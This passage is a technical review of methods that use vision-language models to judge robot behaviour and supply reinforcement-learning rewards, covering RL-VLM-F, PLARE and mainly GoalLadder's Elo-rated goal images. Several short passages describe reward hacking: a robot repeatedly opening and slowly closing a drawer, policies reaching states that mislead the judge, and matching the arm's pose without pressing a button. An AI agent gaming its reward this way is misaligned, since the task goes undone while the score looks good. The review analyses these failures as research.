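The second network compares the images in both orders. It gives a reward of 1 only if the probability that the new image is better exceeds 52% in one order and the probability that the old one is better is below 48% in the other. For example, if the network favours whichever image comes first, it might give 70% to the new image in one order and 60% to the old one in the other, and the reward would be zero. Without this check, performance dropped noticeably. Using the VLM's own comparison as the reward at every step was also worse than using the trained network, which averages over many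 labels.

On the six control tasks, both VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F reached 100% success. The differences appeared in Minecraft, with Gemini-2.0-Flash as the judge for both.

| Minecraft task | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L | Detailed hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 53% | 85% | 99% |
| Milk a cow | 50% | 95% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 47% | 70% | 67% |
| Hunt a cow | 29% | 52% | 58% |

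These figures come from three runs with five test episodes each, measured at the point in training where the agent did best. The gains are large, but the robot can exploit the reward if the network detects a drawer opening but misses it closing slowly. The robot can then collect reward by repeatedly opening the drawer and slowly closing it, as it could with a plain bonus for every opening.

### The same accuracy, different results

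Success rates are a poor measure of label quality. In the PLARE experiment, the labels for three tasks were almost equally accurate, but the success rates differed widely. For comparison, Luu and colleagues trained one policy to imitate all the recordings, about half of which were successful, and another on true labels.

| Task | Label accuracy | Imitation | VLM labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
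| Drawer-open | 70.0% | 61.5% | 84.9% | 87.0% |
| Sweep-into | 69.4% | 49.3% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Door-open | 70.0% | 57.5% | 70.9% | 85.0% |
| Plate-slide | 80.7% | 39.1% | 58.7% | 57.0% |

In drawer-open, agents trained on VLM labels improved over imitation by about nine tenths as much as agents trained on true labels. In sweep-into and door-open, they improved by only about half as much. The difference may be because most labeling errors in drawer-open were harmless near ties, but the published accuracy does not separate errors by size. Plate-slide had the most accurate labels but the lowest success rate. True labels helped no more than VLM labels there, so something other than label noise limited learning.

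An agent can also succeed with a very poor judge. Chen and colleagues found that CLIP was right on only 54% of the rope pairs and 56% of the soccer pairs, yet agents trained with CLIP's similarity score as the reward reached 100% success on both tasks at their best point in training. On the task of moving a glass of water, Gemini was right on 70% of pairs when the prompt asked for a description first, but on only 58% with the direct prompt. The training runs used the direct prompt and also reached 100% success.

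Most of these studies didn't measure how often the VLM was wrong during training. They usually tested it on images chosen in advance, but the robot produces different images as it improves. This doesn't apply to PLARE, whose recordings were fixed before training began. For methods that collect new images, the error rate could rise late in training, when most states are close to the goal and more pairs are nearly tied. It could also rise if the policy finds states that mislead the VLM. A simulator provides the true positions at every step, so researchers could check each label as it arrives and record which kind of error is becoming more common.

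## GoalLadder: choosing a goal image by rating candidates

GoalLadder uses the VLM's labels to choose one picture rather than to train a reward model, and the robot then learns to make its surroundings look like that picture. Zakharov and Whiteson, who presented the method at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, argue that a reward model can fit wrong labels along with right ones, whereas a rating lets later comparisons correct earlier mistakes. The method needs a one-sentence instruction and a task whose goal is visible in a single image.

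### One cycle of training

The program starts by filling a buffer with random images as candidates. For the robot-arm tasks, it then repeats these steps:

1. The robot acts according to its current policy, and the program stores the images.
2. Every 500 steps, the program draws five images from the latest episode and asks the VLM whether each is closer to the goal than the top-rated candidate.
3. An image that wins becomes a new candidate, with the average rating of the buffer as its starting rating. If the VLM prefers the old image or has no preference, the program discards the new one.
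4. In the same session, the program draws five pairs of candidates, asks the VLM about each pair and updates their Elo ratings, with the usual scale of 400 and step of 32.
5. Every 5,000 steps, the program deletes the lowest-rated candidates beyond ten and makes the top-rated one the target.
6. The robot trains on a reward that increases as its current image gets closer to the target.

Zakharov and Whiteson measure how close two images are with an autoencoder, which they train without labels on the images the robot collects. One network compresses each 256-by-256-pixel image into 16 numbers, and another reconstructs the image from them. The distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their sets of 16 numbers.

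The program rescales closeness to a range from 0 to 1 and raises it to the 20th power to get the reward. A closeness of 0.95 gives a reward of 0.36, 0.9 gives 0.12, and 0.5 gives about a millionth, so nearly all the reward is near the target. When the target changes, the program also updates the network that measures distance and recomputes the rewards for all stored experience, but the reward function stays the same between changes.

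### Which errors each stage corrects

Suppose the VLM wrongly rejects a better state 40% of the time. If the program draws five images of such states and the errors are independent, the VLM rejects all five with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so there is about a 99% chance that at least one gets into the buffer.

The program first has to sample such an image. In Müller and Kudenko's experiments with the same simulator, episodes last 500 steps. If the drawer is further open than in the target for only ten of those steps, each sampled image has a 2% chance of showing it. There is a 64% chance that the 50 images sampled between target changes include at least one such image, and a 45% chance that the VLM admits at least one. After 20,000 steps, these chances rise to 98% and 91%. Wrong rejections make discovery take about two thirds longer but do not prevent it.

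Wrong admissions would do more harm if every admitted image immediately became the target. Suppose 10% of the drawn images are good, the rest are bad, and the VLM is right 90% of the time when it compares a good image with a bad one. If the target is good, the chance that the next draw replaces it with a bad image is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. If the target is bad, the chance that the next draw replaces it with a good image is 0.1 × 0.9, also 9%. Because the two chances are equal, the target would be bad half the time in the long run.

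The buffer solves this problem because it keeps a good image available after a bad one gets in. If the buffer holds one good candidate and nine bad ones, and the good one wins 90% of its comparisons, its rating rises by about 105 points on average over its first ten comparisons. The bad candidates are mostly compared with each other, and over ten comparisons chance gives their ratings a standard deviation of about 42 points, so the good image will usually have the highest rating.

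The target does not have to be the best state. If it is image 8 of the ten drawer images, the robot still has to reach the handle and pull, and it may sometimes open the drawer as far as in image 9 or 10. The VLM can then add one of those images to the candidates. But until the target changes, opening the drawer further than in image 8 lowers the reward, because it moves the robot away from the target image. A near-best target is therefore useful only if the robot keeps exploring beyond it.

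None of these stages corrects a systematic error. If the VLM mistakes an image of a hidden, shut drawer for one of an open drawer and prefers it 90% of the time, that image will be admitted and rise to the top of the ratings. Images of open drawers will then be admitted only 10% of the time, and those that are admitted will lose most of their rating comparisons.

The robot can't exploit such an error as directly as it could with a reward model. It gets no reward for reaching a state that the VLM overrates until the program has drawn an image of that state, admitted it and rated it highest. But a run of a million steps includes 10,000 admission draws. If one image in 1,000 misleads the VLM in this way, the program will draw about ten such images, and any one of them could become the target.

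### Fifty rating comparisons per target

Zakharov and Whiteson tested GoalLadder on five robot-arm tasks from Meta-World and two simpler control tasks, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and MountainCar (driving a car up a hill). They queried the VLM less often on the simpler tasks.

| | Meta-World | CartPole | MountainCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in a run | 1,000,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Steps between query sessions | 500 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
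| Rating comparisons between target changes | 50 | 12.5 on average | 12.5 on average |
| Comparisons per candidate between target changes, with ten candidates | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rating comparisons in the whole run | 10,000 | 750 | 250 |

Ten candidates form 45 pairs, so in Meta-World the model compares each pair about once between target changes. Each candidate gets fewer comparisons if many new images enter, because the program deletes the surplus only every 5,000 steps. If ten enter at an even pace, the older candidates get about seven comparisons each and the new ones about three. A new candidate that wins 80% of its comparisons still has a 10% chance of losing at least two of its first three. The program may then delete it and have to find a similar state again.

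Ten comparisons are too few for an Elo rating to settle. A new candidate that wins 80% of the time eventually settles 241 points above its starting rating, but it gains only about 78 points in its first ten comparisons. It gains half of the 241 points in about 9,000 steps and 90% in about 34,000. If the highest-rated candidate has a large lead, a better one may therefore be passed over at several target changes, which is a short delay in a run of a million steps.

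The ratings also keep fluctuating, and at this step size one candidate's lead over another has a standard deviation of about 75 points. If two candidates are nearly equal, an undeserved lead shrinks to 37% of its size after about 22 comparisons each, or 11,000 steps. A near-best image will therefore sometimes be the target for a while, which does little harm if it looks almost the same as the best one.

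Larger differences in quality show up in the ratings faster. In the Window Open task, the ratings stayed close together for the first 50,000 steps, which included about 500 comparisons. The robot then reached a clearly better state, and the rating for that state's image quickly rose above the others.

In MountainCar, GoalLadder compared a candidate only two or three times between target changes, and the agent still learned the task. Ratings based on so few comparisons can't have been precise, so the task must have been easy to judge or learnable even with a poor target. RL-VLM-F, which uses no ratings, also solved it.

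### Order bias in the admission query

In the paper, the admission query lists the current best image first and the new image second. If the program always sends them in this order, order bias affects every admission in the same direction.

If the VLM picks the second image in 40% of comparisons regardless of content and answers the rest correctly, every better image enters the buffer, but so do 40% of the worse ones. If 45 of the 50 images drawn between target changes are worse than the current best, 18 of them enter. These 18 and the five better images more than triple the buffer's size before the next deletion, which leaves fewer comparisons for each candidate.

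A bias of the same strength towards the first image excludes all the worse images but also 40% of the better ones, as in the five-sightings example. A much stronger bias causes long delays. In the drawer task, Ovis2's preference for the second image is equivalent to choosing it regardless of content in 89% of answers. With an equally strong preference for the first image, a better state would be admitted only 11% of the time, and admitting one with 95% probability would take 26 sightings.

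The rating stage is less vulnerable to position bias if the random draw of a pair also decides which image comes first, because the bias then favours no candidate. Randomising the order in GoalLadder's admission query would have the same benefit without requiring extra questions.

Zakharov and Whiteson used Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now an old model, and did not report its order bias.

### The scores printed for wins, losses and draws

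Standard Elo gives 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a draw. The GoalLadder paper lists the scores as −1, 1 and 0 and the outcomes as "win", "loss" and "draw". Matched in that order, the scores would make winners lose points and put the worst candidate on top, which is the opposite of what the paper's pictures of the buffer show.

If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, better candidates still tend to rise in the ranking, but each comparison removes 32 points from the buffer's total rating, whereas standard Elo removes none. Between two equally rated candidates, for example, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 48, while a draw lowers both ratings by 16. With ten candidates and 50 comparisons between target changes, the average rating falls by 160 points.

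Ratings fall unevenly because some candidates are drawn more often than others. An equal fall would do no harm, since only the order matters and new candidates start at the current average. An average candidate loses 16 points per comparison, and the number of comparisons per candidate has a standard deviation of 2.8, so the uneven draws add random variation of about 45 points to each rating.

The gaps between ratings would also be wider. If two candidates are compared only with each other and the better one wins with probability p, its expected score settles at 2p − ½ instead of p. A candidate that wins 60% of the time then leads by 147 points instead of 70. If it wins at least 75% of the time, its lead never stops growing.

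In an example in the paper's overview diagram, one candidate's rating rises from 850 to 860 and the other's falls from 820 to 810. The total stays the same, as in standard Elo, but it would change with the scores printed in the paper.

### Results on seven tasks

Zakharov and Whiteson ran each method three times per task. GoalLadder averaged about 95% success, compared with about 45% for RL-VLM-F, which used the same VLM and query rate. Two methods based on the similarity between text and images or video failed on most tasks. GoalLadder nearly matched an agent trained on the simulator's reward, and clearly beat it at opening the drawer, where that agent sometimes reached the handle without learning to pull it.

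RL-VLM-F solved CartPole, MountainCar and closing a drawer, but struggled with opening a drawer, opening a window, pressing a button and sweeping a cube into a hole. Its average success rate was 45%, so if it succeeded every time on the three easy tasks, it averaged about 4% on the other four. However, the paper plots reward instead of success for CartPole and MountainCar and doesn't define success for them, so the average may cover only the five Meta-World tasks. In that case, the same calculation gives about 31% on the four hard tasks.

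Three runs per task is a small sample, because results with VLM labels can vary widely between runs. But a difference of 50 points across several tasks is too large to be due to chance.

GoalLadder learned the Meta-World tasks after about 4,500 queries on average. At ten queries per session, that is 225,000 steps and 45 target changes. Zakharov and Whiteson compare this with PEBBLE, which trains a reward model on preferences between clips of behaviour. PEBBLE needed about 15,000 labels to reach the same performance. Its labels came from the true reward, so label errors cannot explain why it needed more than three times as many.

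### Whether the rating explains the success

Zakharov and Whiteson credit both the rating and the learned image space, but they did not test them separately, and the paper has no run without Elo. They tried the VLM on pairs of images before the main experiments but give no error rate. To support the claim that the best image rises to the top, they show pictures of the candidates during training, but they don't report how often the top-rated image was actually the best.

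The comparison with PEBBLE suggests that the image space matters a lot. A reward model must learn from labels how good every state is. GoalLadder needs labels only to choose the target, and the autoencoder supplies the rest of the reward from unlabelled images. This could save queries even if the VLM made no mistakes and GoalLadder needed no ratings.

RL-VLM-F has also done much better on Drawer Open in another study. Katkuri and colleagues reached 92% with it and a newer VLM, using only 728 labelled pairs in 100,000 steps.

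Zakharov and Whiteson attribute RL-VLM-F's poor results partly to a lack of feedback. But five pairs every 500 steps is the same rate as the 40 pairs every 4,000 steps that Wang and colleagues used for the drawer task in the original study. At this rate, a million steps yield 10,000 labels, more than 13 times as many as Katkuri and colleagues used.

The pictures may be a better explanation. Wang and colleagues made the robot arm transparent and pointed the camera at the object, as did Katkuri and colleagues. Zakharov and Whiteson left the simulator's images unchanged for all methods. VLMs can be very sensitive to such choices. Katkuri and colleagues needed several attempts with different camera settings to find tasks that worked, and the VLMs they tried had particular trouble with grasping. GoalLadder's success with unchanged images is more impressive because a method that needs no special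 camera or transparent arm is easier to use on a real robot. But RL-VLM-F can do better than 45% with clearer pictures.

Even with clearer pictures, RL-VLM-F usually failed to close a door or press a button in the study by Katkuri and colleagues, although those runs were a tenth as long as GoalLadder's.

Repeated comparisons probably still help. In the example with 10% good images, a program that always switched to the latest winner would have a bad target half the time, while a buffer with ratings would usually rank the good image first. This argument supports any method that keeps the results of earlier comparisons. Counting wins might work as well as Elo, particularly with so few comparisons per candidate.

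Zakharov and Whiteson acknowledge that visual similarity may be a poor measure of progress on some tasks. The autoencoder learns to reproduce pixels, so a large robot arm can affect the 16 numbers more than a small button that has moved slightly. The robot could then earn most of the reward by matching the arm's position in the target picture without pressing the button. A perfect ranking would not prevent this. Zakharov and Whiteson suggest using better image representations.

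GoalLadder is also limited to goals that a single image can show, which rules out tasks such as running at a steady speed. The paper proposes an extension to video. The cost of VLM queries prevented tests in more environments. Two 2026 studies, one by Müller and Kudenko and the other by Katkuri and colleagues, used some of the same tasks but compared their methods with RL-VLM-F, not GoalLadder, so their results do not test GoalLadder's reported 95% success rate.

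### An experiment to isolate the rating

To find out what the rating contributes, one could keep the admission stage, the image space and the number of queries the same, and change only how the program chooses the target every 5,000 steps.

| Rule for choosing the target | What a comparison with Elo would show |
|---|---|
| The most recently admitted image | Whether rating the candidates helps at all |
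| A random candidate from the buffer | Whether admission alone provides good enough targets |
| The candidate with the highest share of wins | Whether the Elo formula matters |
| The truly best candidate, according to the simulator | How much the remaining rating errors cost |

The most important comparison is with the rule that chooses the most recently admitted image as the goal. This rule needs no rating queries, so the program should use those queries for admission instead, keeping the total equal. For the random rule, the program should still collect ratings to decide which candidates to delete, so that it builds the buffer the same way as with Elo.

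To test whether the rating makes GoalLadder robust, the simulator could act as the judge, with a known share of its answers flipped. If the rating is responsible, GoalLadder's advantage over a version that uses the most recently admitted image as the goal should grow as the flip rate rises from zero. If both versions get worse at the same pace, the robustness comes from elsewhere. Flipping only the admission answers, and then only the rating answers, would show which stage tolerates more errors.

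Random flips would not show how systematic errors affect the method, so the experiment also needs runs with a real VLM. The simulator can record the true positions in every comparison, so the VLM's error rate can be measured at each stage to see whether it changes as the robot improves.

Changing the reward would test the image space. One group of robots would train on the distance to the top-rated image, and another on a reward model fitted to the same comparisons. Both groups should see the same kind of images, with the arm either visible or transparent.

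Three runs per setting would probably be too few to detect moderate differences. Müller and Kudenko used 20 runs for each accuracy level in their experiment with flipped labels. One GoalLadder run took about 45 hours on one graphics processor, so testing Elo and the four other rules with 20 runs each would take about 4,500 hours for one task and one flip rate.
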